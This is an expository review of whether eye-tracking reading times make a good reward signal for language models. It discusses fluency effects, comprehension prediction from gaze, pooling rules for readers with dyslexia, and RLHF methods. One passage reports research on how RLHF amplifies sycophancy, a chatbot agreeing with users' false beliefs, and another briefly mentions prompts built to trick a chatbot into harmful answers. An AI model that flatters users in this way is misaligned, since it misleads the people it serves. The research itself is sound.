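Experts and novices clearly can learn more from different texts, at least in teaching. There is much less evidence that they would read different answers to the same question faster, and a reversal in learning does not imply a reversal in reading time. McNamara and colleagues' explanation even suggests the opposite. If knowledgeable readers learn more from a text with gaps because they work to fill them, they should read it more slowly per word than the cohesive version. Novices should also read the cohesive version faster, and they learn more from it:

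| | Version that should be faster to read per word | Version from which the reader learns more |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Cohesive | Cohesive |
| Expert who benefits from gaps | Cohesive | Less cohesive |

A reward for easy reading would then favour the cohesive version for both novices and experts, even though experts learn less from it. Recording experts instead of novices would not correct this, because the experts' eye movements would also favour the cohesive version. Psychologists call effort that improves learning a desirable difficulty, and a signal that penalises all effort would penalise this kind too.

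Testing this would require experts and novices to read both a terse and an explained version of the same passage and then answer questions about it. PoTeC has the two groups but only one version of each passage. Existing recordings of people reading chatbot answers are unlikely to provide this comparison, since OASST-ETC let participants skip prompts on unfamiliar topics, which excluded some of the reading that would show what novices find hard.

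## The view that easy reading is the wrong target

Some critics doubt that reading ease is worth rewarding, whoever the readers are. If it isn't, recording a wider range of readers won't help. People slow down when a sentence is badly written or when it contains something new that they want to think about. They speed up when a text is clear, when they already know what is in it, or when they have stopped trying. Reading times don't distinguish between these causes, so a short time is weak evidence that an answer is good.

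The objection applies most directly to gaze-guided generation when the user sets the weight to favour short reading times. GazeReward's reward model instead learns from the ratings whether longer reading times go with better or worse responses, so it could in principle learn that effort is sometimes a good sign. But this works only if the relationship stays the same when the readers, the texts or the measure change. Two studies of people reading chatbot answers give reason to doubt that it does.

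### Reading times on better and worse answers

For OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 24 people, all with at least a master's degree, as they read pairs of responses to the same prompt. Each pair consisted of the two responses that volunteers for OASST1 had ranked furthest apart. Readers saw one response at a time and then picked the better one. They spent longer per word on the responses that the volunteers had ranked lower, with a difference in total reading time of 0.20 standard deviations. These responses also had longer first fixations and more fixations per word.

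This result favours reading ease, and word length cannot explain it. Longer words normally take more time to read, yet people read the preferred responses faster per word even though their words were longer. However, the preferred responses were also longer overall, and people may skim more as an answer goes on. That would lower the time per word without the text being any easier.

The difference is too small to help much in choosing between two answers. If the differences follow a bell curve, the lower-ranked response took longer per word in about 58 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Even this figure comes from reading times averaged over up to three people, which removes some of the variation between readers. When Lopez-Cardona and colleagues repeated the analysis with a gaze predictor of the same design as GazeReward's larger one, the difference in total reading time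 fell to 0.12 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 55 per cent of pairs.

It is also unclear whose preferences the reading times reflect. The readers' own choices matched the volunteers' rankings in only 58 per cent of trials, and in only 42 per cent for one group of three readers. Many of the "rejected" responses were therefore ones their reader had preferred. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept the volunteers' labels because developers would train on those. Chang and colleagues, who used their workers' own choices, start from the opposite pattern, in which people spend longer on responses they like.

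The second study, *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), introduced a dataset called GREAT. Its 38 readers were non-native English speakers on degree courses taught in English. They had at least ten years' experience of the language and rated their own English from basic to advanced. Each read 15 pairs of short answers. As in OASST-ETC, the quality judgements came from other people, here the human judges of MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers.

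Answers with higher scores had more regressions and a longer dwelling time per pixel, but a shorter total fixation time. He and colleagues had predicted the results for regressions and fixation time, but they had expected higher quality to go with faster reading, and so with shorter dwelling time. They nevertheless describe this hypothesis as supported, because longer dwelling could reflect engagement with a good text. That explanation may be right, but it did not follow from their prediction. If a long reading time can indicate either effort or engagement, a developer cannot know in advance which answers to reward.

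He and colleagues did not control for the length of the texts, which makes the results harder to interpret. They counted regressions over a whole text, so a longer text had room for more of them. If dwelling time per pixel is roughly the reading time divided by the amount of text, then

total time ≈ time per pixel × pixels of text

and a text can take more time per pixel but less time in total only if it is shorter. The two time measures would then suggest that the better answers were shorter, while the regressions would be easier to explain if they were longer. The associations were also weak. The three eye measures together explained about 10 per cent of the variation in scores.

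| | OASST-ETC | GREAT |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 24 people with at least a master's degree and high proficiency in English | 38 students, experienced but non-native users of English |
| Source of the quality labels | OASST1 volunteers | MT-Bench judges |
| Readers' agreement with the labels (%) | 58 | 80 |
| Texts | 720 responses, averaging 58 words | 39 texts, averaging 65 words |
| Layout | One response at a time | One text at a time in very large type, then both together for rating |
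| Treatment of readers | Averaged | Analysed separately |
| Time on better answers | Less per word | More per pixel, less in total |
| Regressions on better answers | Not reported | More |

It is unclear whether the readers caused the conflict, because the labels, texts, layout and measures also differed, and any of them could have changed the result. Non-native students might dwell on good answers because those answers use a richer vocabulary, for example, but OASST-ETC required only high proficiency, so some of its readers may have been non-native speakers too. To isolate the effect of the readers, a researcher would need to give both groups the same answers in the same layout and compare them on the same measure, with text length controlled.

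### Why easy text seems true

Even a stable link between reading ease and ratings would not prove that easy answers are better, because ease can influence the ratings themselves. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information fluency. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. The students judged the easily visible statements true more often than chance and the less visible ones true at about the chance rate, although the colour gave no information about whether a statement was true.

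The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 for repeating a statement in a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues. Language models also don't choose the colour of their text. But fluency has many other sources, and *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) includes the familiarity of a speaker's accent among them. Because listeners are used to different accents, the same statement can be more fluent for one group than for another. If wording works the same way, the people whose reading shaped a model will find its answers, including wrong ones, slightly more convincing than other people do.

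Ease can still be a reasonable clue to truth. If most of the statements people hear repeatedly are true, a familiar statement is more likely to be true than an unfamiliar one. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate fluency with falseness instead, although this was harder when the fluency came from repetition than from colour contrast. Training a model to make every answer easy to read would remove whatever value the clue has, because its true and false answers would be equally fluent. Raters respond to fluency too, so their ratings could not fully correct for this, and developers would have to check the facts separately.

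### Helpful and unhelpful difficulty

Making things easier can also reduce what people remember. The psychologist Robert Bjork based his 1994 idea of desirable difficulties on this effect. In an experiment by Roediger and Karpicke (2006), students read a short passage and then either reread it or tried to recall it. Those who reread it remembered more after five minutes (81 per cent against 75) but less after a week (42 per cent against 56).

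Gaps in a text may help some knowledgeable readers for a similar reason. However, difficulty does not help merely by slowing people down. In 2007 Alter and colleagues gave 40 students problems with tempting wrong answers, such as working out the price of a ball when a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more. Ninety per cent of the students who read the problems in a clear font made at least one mistake, compared with 35 per cent of those who read them in a hard-to-read font. They attributed this to the difficult font making people think more carefully.

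Later research did not support this finding. Meyer and colleagues (2015) combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found that a hard-to-read font had no effect on how many problems people solved. It slightly increased response times, but there was little sign that it made people reason more carefully. A 2018 meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues found that making text harder to see did not improve learning.

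A hard-to-read font and a useful gap in an explanation could add the same number of milliseconds per word, but only the gap would teach the reader anything. Rewarding a model for long reading times would make no more sense than rewarding it for short ones, because the model could earn the reward by writing badly.

### Treating effort as a cost

Defenders of reading ease can reply that most of the effort people spend on a text is useless. A rare synonym or a tangled sentence doesn't help anyone learn to reset a router, and someone who needs the instructions only once has no reason to remember them next week. Slow readers also lose more time to wasted effort. At the average speeds in Franzen and colleagues' study, a 300-word answer takes an adult with dyslexia 105 seconds and an adult without dyslexia 71.

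This reply is convincing if the easier version leaves the reader with the same understanding. Reading ease then works as a tie-breaker between answers that are equally accurate and equally well understood. A developer who wanted to trade the two off could subtract effort as a cost:

score = percentage of questions answered correctly − λ × reading time in seconds

Here λ sets how many percentage points of comprehension a second of the reader's time is worth. Suppose that readers of answer A get 60 per cent of the questions right and readers of answer B get 85 per cent. One reader takes 20 seconds over A and 26 over B, and another takes half as long again over both. With λ set to 3, the scores are:

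| | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster reader | 60 − 60 = 0 | 85 − 78 = 7 | B |
| Slower reader | 60 − 90 = −30 | 85 − 117 = −32 | A |

The formula gives the slower reader the answer that explains less, although both readers would understand B equally well. Both read A faster, so they agree about which answer is easier. A difference in speed can therefore matter when a system weighs time against something else, even if it does no harm when the system compares only reading times. Dividing each person's times by their usual pace would give both readers answer B. But the slower reader loses nine seconds to B rather than six, and might prefer the shorter answer.

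The alternative is to set a minimum level of comprehension and, among the answers that reach it, choose the one that is quickest to read. With a minimum of 80 per cent, both readers would get answer B. The developer would still have to decide whose comprehension counts, because most newcomers may not understand an answer that 80 per cent of specialists understand.

### What a comprehension signal would need

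Either approach requires a measure of what people understood. The obvious method is to ask them questions after they have read a response and can no longer see it. Some people will already know the answers, so a second group needs to answer the same questions without reading the response. The difference between the two groups' scores estimates how much people learned from the response.

When readers are tested also matters, because the advantage of rereading in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment had reversed a week later. If a chatbot is tutoring a student, only a delayed test can show whether its explanations worked. An immediate test is enough for instructions that someone will follow straight away. Comprehension doesn't guarantee quality in either case, because people can fully understand a false answer.

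Comparing individual responses in this way takes many readers. Suppose that 80 per cent of people answer a question correctly after one response and 85 per cent after another. With a separate group of n people for each response, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / n)

With 20 people per response, this is 12 percentage points, more than twice the difference. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take 460 people per response. A reward model can be trained without that precision for every pair, because errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs, as they do with ratings. But someone would still have to write questions for each comparison, and people would have to answer them, which makes it attractive to infer comprehension from gaze.

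### Predicting comprehension from gaze

So far, gaze reveals little about whether someone has understood a particular passage. *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (Shubi, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) used the recordings of OneStop's 360 native readers, who answered a four-option question after each paragraph. The half who read without knowing the question answered 81 per cent correctly. For them, a model that always predicted a correct answer would be right 81 per cent of the time without detecting a single misunderstanding. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers averaged accuracy on correct answers with accuracy on incorrect ones, which makes chance 50 per cent.

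The best model that used gaze scored 59.2 per cent by this measure, and a model given only the paragraph and the question scored 58.7. The second model did nearly as well because some questions are harder than others, and it had learned which ones from other people's answers. It scored 63.1 per cent for new people answering familiar questions, but only 54.8 for familiar people answering questions on new articles.

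*EyeBench*, a later benchmark by Shubi, Reich and colleagues (2025), standardised the test and applied it to more recordings. The next table shows the results it lists for predicting whether someone answered correctly. Each score is the percentage chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would again score 50. SB-SAT contains recordings of 95 people reading passages from an American college entrance test.

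| Recordings | Reading speed alone | Text alone | Best model using gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneStop | 49.6 | 61.1 | 62.9 |
| SB-SAT | 50.8 | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| PoTeC | 51.9 | 56.3 | 59.0 |

Reading speed, the simplest measure of ease, was almost useless for predicting comprehension. The best gaze models beat the text alone by one to three points, and some of that may be luck, because the table shows the best of many models, chosen after the test. A newer model in *LEXIC* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) combines gaze with word length and word frequency, and is small enough to run on a phone. On OneStop it scored 55.4 for new readers and 52.9 for new texts. Adding surprisal made almost no difference.

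A reward model has to compare texts, so the success of text-only models is not a problem for someone building one. A model that could predict from the text alone how many people would understand it would be very useful. The difficulty is the weak performance on new articles, since a reward model will mostly score text that nobody has read. OneStop has only 486 questions about 30 articles, so a larger collection of questions and answers might help more than better eye tracking.

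Eye movements can help predict how well a person generally understands what they read. In *Using Eye Movements From a "Read-Only" Task to Predict Text Comprehension*, Mézière, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 62 native English speakers read nine stories, some of which they also had to retell afterwards. Participants' eye movements and reading speed on the stories they only read together explained 36 per cent of the variation in how much they recalled of the stories they retold. Reading speed alone explained 10 per cent, and slower readers recalled more.

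People in this study who recalled more tended to have longer total reading times, but also shorter average fixations, longer forward saccades and fewer regressions, so less effort was not simply better. They seem to have moved their eyes efficiently while taking their time overall. A reward for short total reading times would favour the behaviour of people who remembered less. But these are differences between people, and a careful reader may remember more of every text without any text being better written. A reward needs to be based on how the same person's understanding changes from one text to another.

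Earlier studies also disagree on the direction of these effects. In Mézière and colleagues' review of them, Inhoff and colleagues (2018) found better comprehension among people who made longer fixations and more regressions. Southwell and colleagues (2020) found it among people who made shorter fixations, with no reliable link to regressions. The task may explain some of the disagreement. In a 2014 study by Copeland and colleagues, a model using gaze predicted answers with 79 to 89 per cent accuracy when people had seen the questions before or while reading, but 49 per cent when the questions came only after the text. Eye movements may be a much better sign that someone is searching for a particular answer than that they understand the text, and chatbot users often have a specific question in mind. Shubi and colleagues' results do not support this explanation, though, because their models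 did no better when readers had seen the question first.

Gaze contains much more information about the kind of person reading. In EyeBench, the best model scored 83.4 at distinguishing CopCo's readers with dyslexia from its other readers, on a scale where chance is again 50. A system that tries to infer comprehension from gaze could therefore detect dyslexia instead. Shubi and colleagues warn that automatic assessments of this kind could disadvantage non-native speakers, older people and people with disabilities. OneStop's readers were all native speakers without cognitive impairments. If a model learned from them that frequent short saccades go with wrong answers, it would tend to mark readers with dyslexia as having misunderstood texts they had understood.

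## How the pooling rule decides whose reading counts

A developer has to combine many readers' reading times into one score for each response. The method for doing so is called a pooling rule, and two rules can favour different responses on the same recordings. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding how much each person's effort matters. The developer would still have to make that decision even if a laboratory recorded every kind of reader and measured their effort without error.

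### A hundred readers and two responses

In this invented example, 90 typical readers and ten readers with dyslexia all read responses A and B. Everyone in a group has the same reading times. A reader's spread is the standard deviation of their reading times over many texts.

| Readers | Time per word on A (ms) | Time per word on B (ms) | Spread (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 typical readers | 240 | 250 | 50 |
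| 10 readers with dyslexia | 500 | 400 | 200 |

If each response has 100 words, A saves every typical reader one second compared with B and costs every reader with dyslexia ten seconds. That makes 90 seconds saved and 100 lost, so the average of the raw times narrowly favours B. Dividing each reader's times by their own spread before averaging reverses the result:

0.9 × (240 − 250) / 50 + 0.1 × (500 − 400) / 200 = −0.18 + 0.05 = −0.13

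The negative total means that A takes less effort. Other rules divide in the same way:

| Pooling rule | A | B | Choice | Readers with dyslexia needed for B to win (per 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of raw times (ms) | 266 | 265 | B | 10 |
| Average after dividing by each reader's spread | 0.13 lower | – | A | 29 |
| Majority vote | 90 votes | 10 votes | A | 51 |
| Average without the ten (ms) | 240 | 250 | A | B never wins |
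| Equal weight for each group (ms) | 370 | 325 | B | 1 |
| Time of the slower group (ms) | 500 | 400 | B | 1 |

Averaging raw reading times would lead to choosing A if 5 per cent of readers had dyslexia and B if 20 per cent did, even though no individual would read any differently. Both percentages are within the range of published estimates.

If the ten readers instead took 480 ms on A and 500 ms on B, with the other readers' times unchanged, they would still be twice as slow as everyone else, but all six rules would choose A. Their slowness would not affect the choice because both groups would find A easier.

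### Comparing effort between people

Averaging raw times treats a second of reading as the same burden for everyone. The rule uses a unit that people share, and it finds the response that takes the whole group the least time. There is also a general argument for adding up how people fare, based on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) rely on it in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. If a society chooses consistently between risky options and is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, it must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, meaning how good each option is for each person. The theorem does not specify the weights, though, and a second of reading may lower utility more for someone who is already tired from decoding a page.

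Dividing by each reader's spread gives an ordinary variation in one person's reading times the same weight as an ordinary variation in another's. In the example, 100 ms for a reader with dyslexia counts the same as 25 ms for a typical reader. This is sensible if the wide spread is mostly noise, such as readers losing their place and tracker errors, because without it the noisiest readers would dominate the score. But if the spread is wide because hard texts give these readers far more trouble than easy ones, dividing by it removes the difference the developer wanted to measure. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) uses a related idea in reinforcement learning, judging each response relative to the rewards of its own preference group.

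Voting theorists sometimes make people's utilities comparable by assuming that they all run from 0 to 1, a convention that *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) calls mild. With only two responses, this convention produces a majority vote, because each reader gives 1 to the easier response and 0 to the other. The vote requires no judgement about whose effort is greater, and a broken eye tracker can change only one vote, however absurd its readings. But a reader who saves one second counts as much as a reader who loses ten.

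Leaving the ten out gives their effort no weight, as happens when corpus builders screen out people with reading impairments. A developer could defend the exclusion if the recordings were too poor to use, or if only typical readers would use the system.

Weighting each group equally gives one reader with dyslexia as much influence as nine typical readers. This makes sense when the sample reflects who was easy for the laboratory to recruit rather than who will use the system. However, the result can depend on how someone chooses to divide the readers into groups. When reading times are divided by each reader's spread, equal weighting favours B with two groups, but it favours A if the typical readers are split into three groups that read alike.

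Judging a response by its slowest group requires comparing how much effort whole groups make, not only how much they would save. The argument for this rule is that people who find reading hardest have the most to lose from a bad choice. But the rule considers nothing except the slowest group's effort. If typical readers needed 390 ms per word on B, B would still win, because 390 is less than 400. Ninety people would each lose 15 seconds so that ten people could each save ten.

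A group that is slower on every text would also decide every comparison alone, so a speed difference that normally cancels out would matter again. One way to avoid this is to measure each group against its own best response. Readers with dyslexia take 25 per cent longer on A than on B, while typical readers take 4 per cent longer on B than on A. B still wins, but no longer because one group is slower overall.

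### What preference training does with disagreement

The order of two routine steps can change the pooling rule. A developer may average everyone's reading times and then compare the responses, which favours B in the example, or may first work out which response each reader found easier and then train a reward model on those choices, which favours A.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse the latter case. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is not part of the reward model's input. Whether a reader has dyslexia would be hidden context. Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on everyone's preferences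 therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer students a great deal.

Standard preference training provably ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the response to a randomly chosen rival. With two responses, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, but with three it may not. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the example of five people choosing a colour, in which red wins by Borda count although three of the five put blue first.

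The same thing can happen with reading. Suppose that 60 typical readers find A easiest, then B, then C, while 40 readers with dyslexia find B easiest, then C, then A:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

If A and B were the only responses, A would win by 60 votes to 40. Adding C, which everyone finds harder than B, makes B the winner. So the result depends on which other responses are in the data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, and that the number of copies can change the scores.

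Small changes to the training data can also change the voting rule. Many developers give each pair a single label by majority vote before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so A would win again. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues showed in 2025 that standard training also respects majorities if only one person judges each pair. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes a different training objective for each of several voting rules, so that developers choose a rule deliberately.

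The Borda count limits how much a strong reaction can affect the result. If the rivals represent everything a person might have read, a response's score is its average percentile among each person's own responses. If B is at everyone's 50th percentile and times follow bell curves with the spreads in the first example, A is at the 58th percentile for the 90 typical readers and the 31st for the ten with dyslexia, an average of 55. If those ten took 2,000 ms per word on A, their percentile would drop to zero, but the average would drop only to 52 and A would still win. The same change would switch the winner to B if the rule averaged times divided by spread.

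In the Pell Grant example, this limit hurts the people with the most at stake. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

More comparisons would not solve the problem, because a choice does not show how much someone cares. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average a method achieves. Suppose each person makes one comparison, and people choose a response worth 1 to them over one worth 0 about 99 per cent of the time. By the paper's formula, no method can guarantee every possible population more than about 43 per cent of the best achievable average. Nash learning, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average, reaches this limit.

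Gölz and colleagues find that standard training can do far worse when it must also keep the model close to its original behaviour. But in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues examine a version that caps extreme rewards and conclude that standard training is a decent way to maximise average utility.

Reading times could supply some of the missing information, since a difference of 100 ms can be told apart from one of 10 ms. Halpern and colleagues cite research in which the time people take to choose reveals how strong their preference is. But a developer who uses the size of differences in reading time has to decide again whether a millisecond means the same for every reader.

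The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give every response any score. Real reward models have to fit all comparisons with the same parameters. Ge and colleagues proved that a simple model of this kind can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator, whereas every pooling rule above gives the right answer when all readers agree.

### How training enlarges a small lead

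A narrow win can determine nearly every answer that users receive. Reinforcement learning raises the score while a penalty keeps the model near its original behaviour, and its ideal result has a simple form:

new probability of a response ∝ original probability × exp(k × score)

Here k is the strength of the training. Suppose the original model writes answers like A and answers like B equally often, and each A-type answer scores 0.13 higher, as in the first example. With these scores fixed, the share of B-type answers falls to 47 per cent when k is 1, 21 per cent when k is 10 and 2 per cent when k is 30. At 2 per cent, readers with dyslexia would hardly ever get the kind of answer that is easier for them.

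A system can also write several answers and show the one with the highest score. If every A-type answer outscores every B-type answer, the system shows a B-type answer only when all its drafts are type B. With eight drafts, each equally likely to be either type, the chance of that is one in 256. The size of the lead makes no difference. If the average of raw times put B ahead by even one millisecond, typical readers would get B almost every time.

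Real scores vary within each type, so the two types' scores will overlap. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact condition for the general case. Training makes a trait more common if, among the original model's responses, the trait is positively correlated with exp(k × score). The change is largest when the original model is about equally likely to show the trait or not, and there is none if it always or never shows it. They studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, but the theorem covers any trait, including sentence length or the use of rare words. In their experiments, gaps in reward changed the models' behaviour in every set-up.

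The original model's tendencies can add to the effect. Suppose 60 per cent of readers prefer A, and the original model writes A 80 per cent of the time. Standard training with k at 1 multiplies the model's odds of 4 to 1 by the readers' odds of 1.5 to 1, giving 6 to 1. A's share rises to 86 per cent, further from the readers' 60 per cent. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case, in which one preference disappears from the output, preference collapse.

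### Training for the worst-served group

Some methods are designed to protect minorities. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to maximise the score of whichever group it serves worst. The method works without data on who belongs to which group. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own annotators and repeats until the groups stop changing. Then, at every step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest score and trains the language model to raise that score.

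One of their tests was about reading level. GPT-4 played two groups of annotators, one that wanted answers an elementary school student could easily understand and another that wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could. With equal groups, a single reward model predicted the PhD-level group's choices correctly 70 per cent of the time. When the other group was ten times as large, this fell to 42 per cent, worse than guessing. GPT-4 also judged how often the trained models' answers beat those of the original model:

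| Training | Wins for the elementary-level group (%) | Wins for the PhD-level group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1 | 45.1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 |

These results are weaker than they look. The judgements covered only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about seven points. MaxMin-RLHF also learned its reward models from equal groups, so the fair comparison is with the top row. No answer can be both easy for a child and too hard for anyone without a doctorate, so the gains for both groups probably come partly from qualities that either group would like.

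Protecting the worst-served group also requires identifying it correctly. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) warns that measured gains for the worst group depend on which group happens to come last and on how many groups the researchers define. Suppose ten groups of ten people have the same true average reading time, and individual times have a standard deviation of 200 ms. By chance alone, the slowest group will appear about 97 ms slower than that average, and training for that group would fit the model to noise.

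Siththaranjan and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't require anyone to define groups. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, which is wide where people disagree, and the developer can judge the response by the low end. They tested this on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, one version of the model scored the harmful answer higher in 32 per cent of cases. Judging by the low end cut this to 13 per cent and left the model's accuracy on helpfulness unchanged. The disagreement in these ratings came from two different sets of instructions, so the method still needs to be tested on different kinds of readers.

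A less drastic option is to set a limit on harm and maximise total welfare within it. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive training methods for this, and show that protecting the worst-off person is a special case. In the first example, a developer could rule out any response that takes a group more than 10 per cent longer to read than that group's best response. This would exclude response A, which takes readers with dyslexia 25 per cent longer. With a limit of 30 per cent, both responses would qualify, and the developer would choose the one with the better average. Someone still has to make a value judgement when choosing the limit, but setting a number makes that judgement explicit.

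All these methods produce one model that gives everyone the same kind of answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the response depend on the user's groups, which may overlap. Their guarantee limits the distortion for every named group at once, measured against the best single mix of responses for that group. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mix. In the reading example, typical readers could get A and readers with dyslexia could get B, but only if the system knew each user's group.

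## Fitting the signal to each reader

A developer who can give different readers different answers does not need to pool their reading times. In the example of 90 typical readers and ten readers with dyslexia, each group can get the response it finds easier, A for the typical readers and B for the readers with dyslexia. This saves 90 seconds in total compared with giving everyone B, and 100 seconds compared with giving everyone A. It helps only because the two groups rank the responses differently. If one group were simply slower, fitting the signal to each group would lead to the same answers as pooling.

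### From groups to single readers

The simplest method is to train the gaze predictor on a different group of readers. Säuberli and colleagues designed theirs so that a developer can swap it for one trained on another group, "provided that sufficient eye-tracking data exists for that group". Less data is needed if the model has already been trained on other readers. *Eyettention II* predicts fixations one at a time from the text and the fixations so far. A version trained on CELER's native readers and tested on ZuCo mispredicted fixation durations by 75 ms on average, compared with 36 ms for a version trained on ZuCo. A version trained on CELER and then on ZuCo also had an average error of 36 ms. After training on CELER, a few hundred ZuCo examples were enough for large improvements, whereas a model trained on ZuCo alone needed thousands to do as well, especially in predicting where the eyes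 would land. A team with few recordings of readers with dyslexia could likewise start from a large corpus of typical readers.

In the same experiment, both sets of recordings came entirely from native English speakers, so the doubled error must have come largely from differences in equipment, layout, texts and laboratory. A team that recorded readers with dyslexia in one laboratory and used recordings of typical readers from another could easily mistake a difference between laboratories for a difference between groups.

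*Eyettention II* also adapts to individuals by learning a vector of 16 to 128 numbers for each reader, along with its other parameters. On new sentences, the best version reduced the error in fixation duration from 63.2 to 60.6 ms for English readers and from 61.4 to 57.8 ms for Chinese readers. Some of this gain probably comes from learning each person's usual pace, which cancels out when comparing two responses read by the same person. The vectors exist only for people in the training data, so a new user would have to supply recordings first.

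In *Beyond the Average Reader*, Scozzaro, Delsanto and Radicioni (2025) tried to fit a predictor to a new reader using very little of that reader's data. They used the Provo corpus, whose 84 readers all came from one American university. For each reader, they took the first fixation duration and the number of fixations on every word of ten short texts. They then found the 20 other readers with the most similar values and trained a predictor on the average of those 20. A score combining three measures of accuracy rose by 7 to 11 per cent, depending on the type of model. The best model's score rose from 36.0 to 40.1 out of 100. A single text of 42 words and punctuation marks was enough to find useful matches.

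One person's reading times are too noisy to learn from alone, so a predictor trained on just the reader's own recordings scored 32.5, below the predictor trained on everybody. Adjusting the best model with the reader's own data lowered its score to 33.2.

Predictors trained on the average of all readers came within 50 ms of the average first fixation duration for up to 95 per cent of words, but within 50 ms of a particular reader's for only about 31 per cent. The same noise explains much of this gap, so the lower figure does not show that the average describes hardly anyone. Suppose a reader skips a third of the words, which count as zero, and fixates the rest for 210 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 60 ms. If nothing in the text predicted which words they would skip or linger on, even the best guess would be within 50 ms for only 40 per cent of words.

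Statisticians usually deal with noisy individual data by combining them with the group's. To estimate how much an extra letter costs one reader, a team could use

estimate = w × (the reader's own figure) + (1 − w) × (the group's average)

w = V / (V + E/n)

where V is the variance of the true cost between readers, E is the error variance of a figure based on one text, and n is the number of texts the person has read. If the true cost has a standard deviation of 5 ms between readers and a single text measures it with a standard error of 20 ms, V is 25 and E is 400. The reader's own data then get 6 per cent of the weight after one text, 50 per cent after 16 and 86 per cent after 100. A chatbot could start every user on a general predictor and move towards a personal one over a few weeks. None of the experiments above tested this, and they all measured errors in milliseconds or in where the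 eyes went. Nobody has yet shown that a fitted predictor ranks two texts in the reader's own order more often than a general one does.

Personalisation can work without an eye tracker. Bingel, Paetzold and Søgaard's Lexi (2018) is a browser tool that replaces difficult words and updates its model of the reader from their feedback on the replacements. Gooding and Tragut (2022) trained models to predict which words a particular person would find hard, choosing which words to ask that person about so that the models needed only a few answers. Personal models predicted an individual's difficulties best. Such a model could learn that a Spanish speaker finds "tolerate" easy but "put up with" hard, which a general predictor for non-native readers would get wrong. To account for subject knowledge, Škrjanec and Demberg (2026) matched a language model to the reader's field of study, which a user can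 state in one word.

### GazeSummary

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GazeSummary*, dispensed with training and gave a language model the reader's own gaze as part of the prompt. They asked ten people to read two passages of 700 to 800 words from an English test, concentrating on two assigned topics that each had a paragraph to itself, and then to write a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro also summarised each passage in five ways:

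| Information given with the passage | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Attention spread over all paragraphs |
| Which two paragraphs mattered | More about the assigned topics |
| The sentences with the longest gaze | More about the assigned topics |
| A heat map of gaze over the page | Closest in wording to the reader's own summary |
| Sentences picked by a classifier trained to detect attention | No significant improvement |

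The summaries based on heat maps shared more two-word phrases with the readers' own summaries than those based on paragraph numbers did. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the heat map's finer detail, which shows the words and phrases someone looked at. But no gaze-based summary differed significantly from the generic one on a measure of similarity in meaning.

In a second study, ten people read three passages, each with a writing task in mind, and used a different kind of summary for each task. They rated the heat-map summaries and the ones they had prompted themselves as more useful than the generic ones. Writing a prompt took more time and mental effort, but most people still ranked it first because it gave them more control over the result.

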